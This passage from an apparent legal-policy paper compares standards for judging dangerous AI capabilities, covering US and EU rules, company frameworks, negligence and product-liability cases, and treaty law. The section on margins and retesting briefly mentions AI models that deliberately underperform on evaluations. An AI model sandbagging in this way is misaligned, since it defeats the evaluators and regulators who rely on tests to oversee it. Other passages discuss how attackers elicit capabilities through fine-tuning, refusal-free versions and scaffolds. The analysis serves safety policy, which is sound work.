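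In practice, the duty to report depended on technical conditions rather than the broad definition. The order required the Department of Commerce to write those conditions. Until it did, the order applied a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither Model A nor Model B reached the general threshold of 10²⁶. The wording about easy modification would have affected their reporting duties only if the Department had included something similar in its conditions.

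The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, also covered models below 10²⁶ operations if they "could reasonably be expected" to match a 2024 model above that figure. This wording resembles the reasonably elicitable standard, but it concerned general performance on common tests and did not consider attackers. The draft would probably have covered both models. If training methods became twice as efficient between 2024 and 2026, or about 1.4 times a year, 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would match 10²⁶ in 2024. Even the lowest estimate discussed earlier puts progress at 1.6 times a year.

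The final version, which added a minimum training cost of $100 million, would have covered neither model because neither met the compute condition. Both met the cost condition, since each cost about $156 million to train at the processor price and speed assumed earlier. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute.

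### Recorded capabilities in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The word "recorded" suggests the demonstrated standard, since it refers to results that someone has obtained. The definition doesn't specify whether the model under review also needs a recorded result, but Article 51 suggests that it does, because it refers to an evaluation with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.

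A comparison with recorded results depends on how well evaluators elicited the leading models. If they used an expensive scaffold for those models and a simple one for the model under review, the reviewed model could score lower only because of the difference in method. Such a difference changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The Act also compares general ability, so a specialised hacking model could be very dangerous without matching the most advanced models.

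The Act's compute presumption covers Models A and B because each used five times the 10²⁵ operations that trigger it. Low test scores therefore don't help their developers at this stage, and both have to assess and reduce systemic risks. How thoroughly they have to test is a difficult question, which the Act leaves largely to a code of practice.

### The duty to match misuse actors in the EU's code

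The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers of systemic-risk models can meet these duties. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that developers may instead show compliance by other means, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, apply from 2 August 2026. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

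Appendix 3.2 of the Code is the closest of these texts to a reasonably elicitable standard. Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario, as well as the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to give it. The appendix mentions techniques that include fine-tuning and extra computing time.

The reference actor therefore depends on the scenario, which the developer writes. Samwald and colleagues require only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". A properly matched test of Model A gives 44% if the developer's scenario is about undergraduates and 55% if it is about three experienced engineers. A regulator who suspects that a developer chose a weak attacker would have to challenge the scenario, because the test itself might be faultless.

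Appendix 3.4, on evaluators' resources, gives 20 working days as a guide for the length of testing. A team of three would work about 480 hours in that time, while the three engineers would work 1,560 in three months. The team might therefore satisfy the guide without matching the attacker. Where the two clauses conflict, the duty to match the attacker should take priority, since the number of days alone is not a measure of what an attacker could do. Evaluators could make up for the shorter time with more people or more computing.

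The Code also covers abilities that depend on more than the model's parameters. One of its recitals states that assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software others may integrate the model into and the computing resources available when it runs. Extra running time does not bring a model within the Act, but evaluators should consider it when assessing a covered model. Developers can also use extra running time as a trigger for additional, lighter tests.

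Developers will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, even if nobody amends the Code. It also gives developers less notice than a fixed budget would, because they and regulators may disagree about which methods are the best available.

The Code (Samwald et al.) also requires developers to gather evidence from outside their own tests, such as the capabilities of other models on the market, past incidents and forecasts of algorithmic progress. If several models similar to Model A had each gained 25 points from a published scaffold, the developer of Model A could not reasonably ignore those results just because nobody had tried the scaffold on that model. The Code therefore reduces the advantage of not testing, although the developer still decides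 how widely to search.

### State laws that rely on the developer's own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is simpler than the vetoed bill. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also define models by compute and describe risk as "foreseeable and material".

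SB 53 does not specify how much effort developers must put into eliciting a model's capabilities. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds, and must then follow it. An earlier draft defined dangerous capabilities separately, but legislators removed that definition and moved the list of dangerous acts into the definition of catastrophic risk. A court applying the Act would therefore more likely have to decide whether a risk was foreseeable, or whether the developer had followed its own framework. It would have little reason to decide whether a model "has" a dangerous capability.

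This arrangement gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. If a developer promises to test its model with the effort of an attacker who has $5 million, it breaks the law by testing with the effort of one who has $100,000. It would be much harder to prosecute for the same weak test if it had promised only "appropriate" evaluations. A legislature that wants developers to write their own frameworks could remove this incentive by requiring each framework to state the assumed attacker's skill, money, time and access.

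SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Model A had used enough compute to fall under the Act, and its developer announced that the model could not reach 50%. The developer might sincerely believe this, but after one weak test the belief would be hard to defend as reasonable. An announcement that the model scored 30% under a described method would be true, so it would not need the exception. The exception therefore gives careful developers some reason to report what they did instead of claiming that a capability is absent.

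### OpenAI's adversary and its two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated April 2025) describes the testing effort in more detail than any of these state laws. Evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from the model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They also fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights. OpenAI describes the goal as the "high end of expected elicitation" by people trying to misuse the model.

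This is a reasonably elicitable standard. Its reference actor is demanding but loosely defined, and its reference date is the date of testing. Google DeepMind's "motivated bad actor" is similar. OpenAI's biological threshold concerns help for a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but the framework does not specify a budget or number of months.

Under the rule on fine-tuning, whether Model A crosses the threshold depends on how its developer releases it. Without fine-tuning, the three engineers with $100,000 reach only 41%, so a closed version stays below it. An open-weight version reaches 55% and crosses it. OpenAI therefore treats releasing weights, or letting customers fine-tune, as a change that can require a new assessment. This makes sense for misuse, since people can't fine-tune a model they have no access to, but it relies on the company's security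 to keep the weights from being stolen.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" chosen in advance. If a model stays below these thresholds, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. More expensive work, such as laboratory studies and testing by human experts, may then never take place. Good elicitation in the automated tests is therefore crucial, because a badly chosen scaffold could give Model A a score of 30% and end the inquiry.

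OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet the new laws. It serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the company's framework under the EU's code. Like the earlier document, it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. But it omits the earlier document's passage on the adversary, the model version that doesn't refuse, the best available scaffolds and fine-tuning.

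The document OpenAI designates for legal compliance is less specific about testing effort than the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote voluntarily. One would expect this difference if legal duties reward vague wording, but neither document shows that this was the reason. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so its evaluators may be working exactly as before.

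The newer framework is clearer about uncertainty. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. But the framework's descriptions of cyber risk use different standards for different tiers. The examples for the middle tier include "demonstrated abilities" to automate existing attacks, while the top tier covers what a model with added tools "can" do. A regulator enforcing these tiers would need to know whether a middle-tier finding requires a demonstration.

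In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework because recent progress required an approach that "extends beyond" it. The company had already introduced a new kind of trigger, under which it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models of "Sol capability or higher", meaning GPT-5.6 Sol. Like Anthropic's commitment to report on models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, this trigger compares a model with an existing one.

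### Anthropic's named actors and "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own reference actor:

- **Known types of weapon:** people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, whom the model would significantly help.
- **New types of weapon:** a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, the team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

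When undergraduates do the elicitation, Models A and B score 44% and 34%, both below the 50% threshold. A skilled team with $5 million gets both models above it, at 80% and 70%. An actor with $100,000 would get only one of the two across. These conclusions assume that a 50% score represents the ability in question and that the actors can fine-tune the model.

Both companies also compare a model's help with what people could do using earlier tools. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological help, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for its second threshold. A fixed date keeps small gains between releases from adding up unnoticed, but the baseline becomes less realistic every year because attackers have access to newer models.

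The policy's thresholds identify the attackers but don't specify how hard evaluators must work to imitate them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models and safeguards keep the risk low, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment is. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

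This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Barnett and Thiergart propose. Model A's score of 30% would not be a strong argument by itself. But the requirement is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow if its competitors don't.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research relies partly on evidence from ordinary work. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees, or expects to see, AI progress double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Observing such an acceleration requires no special elicitation, since employees already have good reason to get as much as possible out of the model. This evidence would be of little use for weapons, because regulators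 want to know about a dangerous capability before anyone succeeds in using it.

### Margins and retesting in practice

Anthropic's early experience shows how difficult it is to quantify a safety margin. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for model growth between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

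Some of the evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps. These techniques are among those that take the least effort, so a law that relies on a developer's tests should at least require them.

The same review described a conflict between frequent and thorough testing. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months so they would not have to rush. A legislature that sets a short deadline for retesting could likewise receive more results of lower quality. It might do better to require quick automated checks often and full testing less often.

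OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure. For models that deliberately underperform, it proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. The second option requires an estimate of the hidden ability, which no existing method can reliably provide.

OpenAI's rules on retesting also leave the meaning of "capability" open to dispute. OpenAI promises to monitor new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. Under the newer document, it decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. After the cheap method for Model B appears, the model's parameters are the same, but an attacker can do much more with it. A developer could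 claim that the model's capabilities had not changed, which would be correct under the merely possible standard but wrong under a reasonably elicitable standard with a moving reference date.

### Verdicts on Models A and B

The table shows how each text would classify the model at release. Where a text doesn't define the attacker, the table assumes the three engineers with $100,000 and three months. A "yes" in the last three rows means an adequate test would find the capability.

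| Text | Operative test | Closest standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, broad definition | "Could be easily modified" | Reasonably elicitable, no stated actor | Arguable | Probably no |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test | More than 10²⁶ operations | Compute proxy | No | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or expected performance to match | Compute proxy that adjusts for progress | Probably yes | Probably yes |
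| SB 1047, final version | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Compute proxy | No | No |
| EU AI Act | "Recorded" capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Demonstrated, with a compute presumption | Presumed yes | Presumed yes |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Compute proxy | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Match relevant misuse actors | Reasonably elicitable | Yes (55%) | No (40%) |
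| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High end of expected elicitation | Reasonably elicitable | No if closed (41%), yes if open-weight (55%) | No if closed (33%) or open-weight (40%) |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Named actors and a strong argument | Reasonably elicitable, burden on the developer | No for undergraduates (44%), yes for a team with $5 million (80%) | No for undergraduates (34%), yes for a team with $5 million (70%) |

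## Foreseeability as a test of each standard

SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and several of the other texts do not specify how much testing is enough. A court that had to fill these gaps would probably turn to negligence law. A defendant is negligent if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated a certain kind of harm and taken more care to prevent it. A defendant who never thought of the harm can still be negligent.

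For an AI developer, the question would be what it should have expected other people to get its model to do, whether or not any test had shown it. This resembles the reasonably elicitable standard, and long-settled case law favours that standard over the other two. But the case law also covers some capabilities that the standard leaves out.

### A small but real risk

The leading case on unlikely but serious harm is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). In October 1951 the engineers of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let a large amount of furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, then resumed it after being advised that it was safe. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on floating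 material, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships under repair.

The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought such a fire possible, but only in "very exceptional circumstances". He concluded that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable and rejected the shipowners' negligence claim. The Privy Council, then a court of final appeal for New South Wales, disagreed. It held that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The judges contrasted *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and the House of Lords thought the risk to passers-by small enough to disregard. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineers had no valid reason to ignore the risk of fire, because the spill was illegal and wasted money, and stopping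 it would have been easy.

Some elicitation takes little more effort than closing a valve. The settings that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also made the test less expensive, so a developer that left similar settings off in a hacking test would have trouble finding a valid reason for doing so. It also could not rely on the fact that no recorded score exceeded the threshold, since the shipowners won even though the officers' experience would have been that oil of this kind very rarely caught fire on water.

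The shipowners also had better evidence than the wharf's owner, who had sued over the same fire and lost in 1961 because the judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The wharf's owner could not easily argue that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, because its own manager had resumed welding beside the oil and should then have foreseen it too. At that time, a claimant's own negligence defeated the whole claim in New South Wales. On the shipowners' evidence, the judges in the later case found that the fire was foreseeable.

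### Misuse by other people

The Sydney Harbour fire was an accident, whereas a capability rule is mostly about people who intend harm. The *Restatements* of the American Law Institute, which summarise US common law and often guide courts, cover deliberate wrongdoing by others. If a defendant's conduct was careless because it made another person's crime more likely, that crime does not excuse the defendant. Under this rule, a developer that carelessly released a hacking model could not escape liability simply by blaming the hacker.

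The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Similarly, a developer that tested its model properly for biology but not for hacking would probably not be liable in negligence for a biological attack. This limit on liability fits a law that sets a separate threshold for each dangerous capability.

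The companion *Restatement* on product liability treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Sellers have to allow for some misuse and alteration, but not for every conceivable abuse. The merely possible standard would come close to making developers answer for all such abuse.

### The Hand formula applied to one test

The US judge Learned Hand expressed the weighing of risk against precaution as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A precaution is due if

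B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the loss to the victims (not the developer's own losses, as in the earlier inequality). If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose Model A's developer is considering the $100,000 test that it never ran. As before, the test has a 40% chance of showing that the model is above the threshold, in which case safeguards, delay and lost sales cost the developer $20 million. Suppose also that a model above the threshold has a 5% chance of contributing to an attack that causes $1 billion of damage, and that the safeguards reduce this chance to 1%. The test and any response then cost $8.1 million on average and prevent an expected $16 million of harm (0.4 × 0.04 × $1 billion), so on these figures it is negligent not to test.

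Suppose the first test finds nothing, and the developer considers another with a budget of $5 million. Very few attackers could match that budget, so even if the test reveals the capability, safeguards reduce the chance of an attack by only 0.2 percentage points.

| | $100,000 test | Further $5 million test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it reveals the capability | 40% | 50% |
| Average cost, including the response | $8.1 million | $15 million |
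| Reduction in the chance of an attack if it does | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| Expected harm prevented, $1 billion attack | $16 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm prevented, $100 billion attack | $1.6 billion | $100 million |

The developer should run the second test only if the worst attack would cause far more than $1 billion in damage. The formula therefore helps to choose the reference actor, and it justifies a richer one for pandemics than for ordinary hacking. As L grows, the duty to test moves towards the merely possible standard but does not reach it, because at some point another million dollars of testing would reduce the risk too little to justify the expense.

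The result also depends on which costs a court counts. If B were only the price of the first test, testing would be worthwhile even if safeguards reduced the chance of a $1 billion attack by only 0.03 percentage points. If B also includes the cost of the response, the reduction must be slightly more than two points. There is a good argument for leaving out the part of the $20 million that comes from sales lost to competitors, because this is a loss to the developer but not to society.

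Scholars disagree about how much pressure negligence law will put on AI developers. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it will leave much of the risk uncovered. He reasons that victims have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and that courts are unlikely to hold that deploying the model at all was careless. He favours strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn in a 2024 RAND primer on US tort liability for AI that developers may greatly increase their exposure to liability if they don't follow leading safety practices, such as rigorous adversarial testing.

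A missing elicitation test is one of the easier omissions for a victim to identify, especially if other developers run that test. But following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although most tugs had none. He observed that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Few developers of open-weight models have published adversarial fine-tuning tests, but that would not prove that such tests were unnecessary.

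### Whose knowledge counts

In the EU, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the producer was careless. Since 1985, producers have had a development-risk defence, which protects them if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect.

The main ruling on whose knowledge counts is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British version of the defence referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might have discovered. The European Commission argued that this wording let producers escape liability if they had taken their industry's standard precautions, and so turned strict liability into negligence. The Court dismissed the case, partly because the Commission could not cite any British judgment that interpreted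 the law that way. BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a case note, suggests that the Commission should have waited for such a judgment.

The judges nevertheless explained that the knowledge relevant to what a producer must prove includes the most advanced available anywhere, provided that it was accessible when the product went on sale. The producer's own knowledge and the usual practices of its industry do not matter. The European Court of Justice left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised it, had given the example of research by someone in Manchuria published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could not reasonably be expected to find.

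Under this ruling, a published scaffold would count against Model A's developer even if its engineers had never read the paper and no competitor used the method. A technique that a rival laboratory kept secret would probably not count. Methods that attackers share in a private forum are a harder case, because a developer could learn some of them by paying a security firm to watch the forum.

Unlike the reasonably elicitable standard, the defence has no budget limit. When Model B was released, a developer could have used known methods to bring it to 70% for $5 million. If the defect is that someone can push the model over 50%, the knowledge needed to discover it was available, and the defence fails. If the defect is that someone can do so for $10,000, nobody could have discovered it until the new method existed, and the defence succeeds. Drafters who borrow the development-risk defence for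 AI would therefore have to include the reference actor in the definition of the defect.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which expressly covers software, replaces the 1985 rules for products marketed after 8 December 2026. The old rules would still apply to Models A and B if they were already on sale in Europe by then, although a later update or substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

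A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, which would seem to include a popular scaffold. If a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the producer's liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. The victim still has to show a defect, and while a security hole is plainly one, the ability to write attack programs may be the feature that security professionals pay for.

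The development-risk defence now also refers to knowledge during the period when the product was "within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. For a model on the developer's own servers, that period lasts as long as the service does. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so courts will have to decide whether the developer still has control.

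The definition of a "substantial" modification could reward a lack of foresight. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if it makes the product more hazardous and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment had not "foreseen". A developer could therefore call fine-tuning for hacking a substantial modification if it had never considered the possibility, but not if it had included it in its risk assessment. A capability law should use "foreseeable" instead, so that the test does not depend on what the developer chose to write down.

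If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can also order the producer to disclose relevant material, and it presumes a defect if the producer refuses. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's new law extends disclosure to third parties, which could include a company that tested a model for its developer. A German court can also make a defendant compile existing information into a new document. Like adverse inference, these rules help victims only if someone ran the test.

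Many victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no claim under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, so a company whose network an attacker destroyed would have to rely on other law. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most will probably be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started and 13 had reported no significant progress. The list of finished countries appears to omit Germany, which published its Act on 27 October. States may restrict the development-risk defence for particular categories of product if they can justify it in the public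 interest, and Hungary has done so for medicines. A country could in principle do the same for AI models with dangerous capabilities.

The EU has no common rule for fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and left the matter to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate over liability, including for harm that a system causes during testing. A developer could argue that product liability doesn't cover such harm because it had not yet marketed the system or put it into service.

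Britain, which keeps a version of the 1985 rules, is consulting on whether to treat software and AI as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. Freshfields notes that the Commission is also considering whether the development-risk defence needs to change for products that makers keep updating.

### Which standard fits the case law

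By these rules, the demonstrated standard is too lenient. A court could hold Model A's developer negligent for not running a cheap test based on public methods, and the development-risk defence would not protect the developer, yet the model is lawful under this standard.

The merely possible standard would require too much of developers. Negligence means ignoring a risk that a reasonable person would have acted on, and the Privy Council excluded dangers so "fantastic or far-fetched" that no reasonable person would have paid attention to them. Someone could in theory elicit a dangerous capability from almost any large model, so knowing this doesn't help a developer tell which of its models need more care.

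The reasonably elicitable standard fits better because it depends on realistic attackers and affordable tests. It also improves on negligence law in one respect, because a legislature can describe the reference actor before release, whereas a judge in a negligence case decides what was reasonable only after the harm.

### The problem of hindsight

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In one group, about a quarter thought the risk of a flood was high enough that a city should pay for a precaution against it. Another group learned that the flood had happened, and more than half judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

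Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of cases. Suppose a developer releases ten models and correctly estimates that each has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold within a year. On average, one will cross it. Only that model is likely to end up in court, where the developer will look complacent for having estimated 10%, even though its forecasts were accurate.

This objection is serious if the law leaves "reasonably elicitable" undefined and a court has to interpret it after an attack. It is weaker if the law specifies the actor's budget, skill and time, because a court can then ask whether methods known at release would have brought the model over the threshold within those limits. Hindsight could still affect the answer, since known methods look more promising once someone has combined them successfully. Developers could protect themselves by filing a dated forecast with the regulator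 before release, stating what they expect better-funded testers to achieve and why. Hindsight is much less of a problem when a regulator decides before release, though the regulator may become too cautious after another company's accident.

### Expecting better methods without knowing which

Model B's developer could have predicted that elicitation would improve, though not the method that someone published 14 months later. Negligence law may not require anything more specific. In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, nobody established for certain how the oil caught fire. The Privy Council considered only whether a competent engineer would have known of a real risk of the oil catching fire "in some way".

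An English court applied similar reasoning to the development-risk defence in *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood was infected but at first had no test to identify which bags. The judge held that they could not use the defence once the general risk was known, even if nobody could have detected the defect in a particular bag. Model B's developer would be in a similar position if the industry knew that some models cross the threshold after release but could not tell which.

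The objection is sound, and it shows that foreseeability does not support a reasonably elicitable standard that counts only the methods known at release. But it doesn't support the merely possible standard either, because some improvements are much easier to foresee than others. Suppose that, for earlier models, new methods typically added 15 points in the first 14 months after release, and never more than 30. A properly tested model at 40%, such as Model B, would be likely to cross the 50% threshold, while a model at 10% would not. A reasonable developer would prepare for better methods with the model at 40%, but could decide not to with the model at 10%.

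A legislature could build this into the standard by requiring a margin for future methods, as suggested earlier for open-weight models.

### Compensation and prohibition

The case law is less useful for a treaty that prohibits models with a given capability, because negligence concerns the developer's past conduct, while a prohibition concerns the model. Once the cheap method is public, the care that Model B's developer took at release is therefore a poor reason to leave the model in use.

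The Hand formula is also unsuitable once a prohibition exists. It weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm, but states that agree to ban a capability have already decided that the harm outweighs the benefit. Weighing them again for each model would let a government defend any model it considered valuable enough.

Rival governments would also struggle to apply foreseeability in the same way. Two sets of claimants obtained opposite findings on whether the same harbour fire was foreseeable, although one court heard both final appeals. States with no common court, and with an interest in excusing their own developers, would disagree far more often. Treaty duties about a state's conduct, such as due diligence in supervising its companies, leave more room for foreseeability. For the prohibition itself, negotiators could use foreseeability to choose the reference actor and the allowance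 for better methods, then write the results into the treaty as numbers.

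## Findings made after release, when better methods appear

An allowance for better methods can turn out to be too small. Suppose Model B's developer tested the model before release as thoroughly as a team with $100,000 could, and recorded a score of 40%. If the cheap method raises the same model's score to 60% fourteen months later, a regulator has to decide whether the model has just acquired the capability or had it all along.

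A model's legal position can change after release through three kinds of event: a legislature amends the law, someone finds new evidence of a fact that was already true, or a new method changes what people can do with the model. The table gives an example of each, with the date from which each standard covers the model. In the table, the reasonably elicitable standard assumes the $100,000 team and a reference date that moves forward.

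| Event | Demonstrated | Reasonably elicitable | Merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the law: in month 6, the legislature lowers the threshold to 35%, which affects Model B | Month 6 (40% recorded) | Month 6 (40%) | Release |
| New evidence: in month 9, a university spends $100,000 on Model A, using methods known at release, and records 55% | Month 9 | Release | Release |
| New method: someone publishes the cheap method for Model B in month 14, and the regulator confirms the 60% in month 16 | Month 16 | Month 14 | Release |

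Under the merely possible standard, the new method is only evidence of a capability that Model B always had, so the model was unlawful from the day of release. Under the reasonably elicitable standard, the relevant fact is what the $100,000 team can do, and the new method changes that.

The demonstrated standard can also apply earlier than the reasonably elicitable one. If someone had found the method in month 10 and secretly used it on Model B, a law that counted every test would cover the model four months before the method became public. The developer would be breaking the law because of a result it had never seen, which is another reason to count only results that a trusted body has confirmed.

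The standard also needs to define when a method becomes "available." A paper might appear in month 14, working code in month 15, and a version adapted to Model B in month 16. A regulator could keep a dated list of the methods that count, so developers would not have to argue about when a technique became usable. A public list would also help attackers, so the regulator might send the most sensitive entries only to developers.

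### Old acts and current law

In international law, the rules on which period's law applies to a fact are called intertemporal law. The usual starting point is the *Island of Palmas* arbitration (1928) between the United States and the Netherlands, over a small island south of the Philippines. The United States argued that Spain had discovered the island in the sixteenth century and ceded it along with the Philippines in 1898. The arbitrator, Max Huber, judged the discovery by the law of its time, but he distinguished between creating a right and keeping it. Even if seeing an island had once been enough to acquire it, Spain could keep it only by meeting the requirements of later law, which by the nineteenth century included effective occupation. Nobody showed that Spain had ever governed the island, and Huber awarded it to the Netherlands.

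Releasing an AI model resembles acquiring the right, and continuing to sell access to the model resembles keeping the right. If the legislature lowers the threshold to 35% in month 6, Model B's release remains lawful, but its developer can't rely on that to keep selling access without restrictions.

Huber was dealing with a change in the law, so his distinction is less useful for the events of month 14. The law stays the same when the cheap method appears, and a court only has to apply it to a new fact. The developer therefore cannot complain of retroactive law if the regulator restricts the model from that month onwards.

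Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a similar rule for new treaties. Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ceased to exist, before it entered into force for that state. A new AI treaty would not cover a model that its developer withdrew a year before then, but this rule would not exclude a model still on sale, because that situation would not have ceased. The parties could agree to cover earlier releases as well, but states rarely accept responsibility for the past, according to the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), a set of articles with commentary by a United Nations body of legal experts.

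Criminal law is stricter, because Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits convicting anyone of an act that was not an offence under national or international law when they committed it. After the legislature lowers the threshold in month 6, prosecutors could charge the developer's executives for continuing to sell the model without restrictions, which is new conduct, but not for the original release. The Covenant protects individuals, so whether a company could be fined for the release would depend on national law.

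Under the merely possible standard, this protection might not apply. The statute was already in force when Model B came out, so a prosecutor could argue that the release had always been an offence and that the new method only proved it. Nobody could have known this at the time, so the prosecution would be as unfair as one under a retroactive statute. A court that followed *Staples* would probably acquit for lack of knowledge, but a criminal law should not need that defence to be tolerable.

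Article 15 also gives an offender the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. States get no equivalent benefit when a treaty obligation ends. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France had agreed with New Zealand to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years, but failed to do so. The tribunal held that France was still responsible for this breach after the obligation had expired. A state that broke an AI treaty by allowing a prohibited release would likewise remain responsible even if the parties later raised the threshold.

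### When a breach begins and ends

Under Article 13 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. The commentary cites an 1850s claims commission that considered American complaints that British authorities had seized slave ships and freed the people on board. The umpire held Britain responsible for the incidents that occurred while the slave trade was still considered lawful, but not for those after nations had prohibited it.

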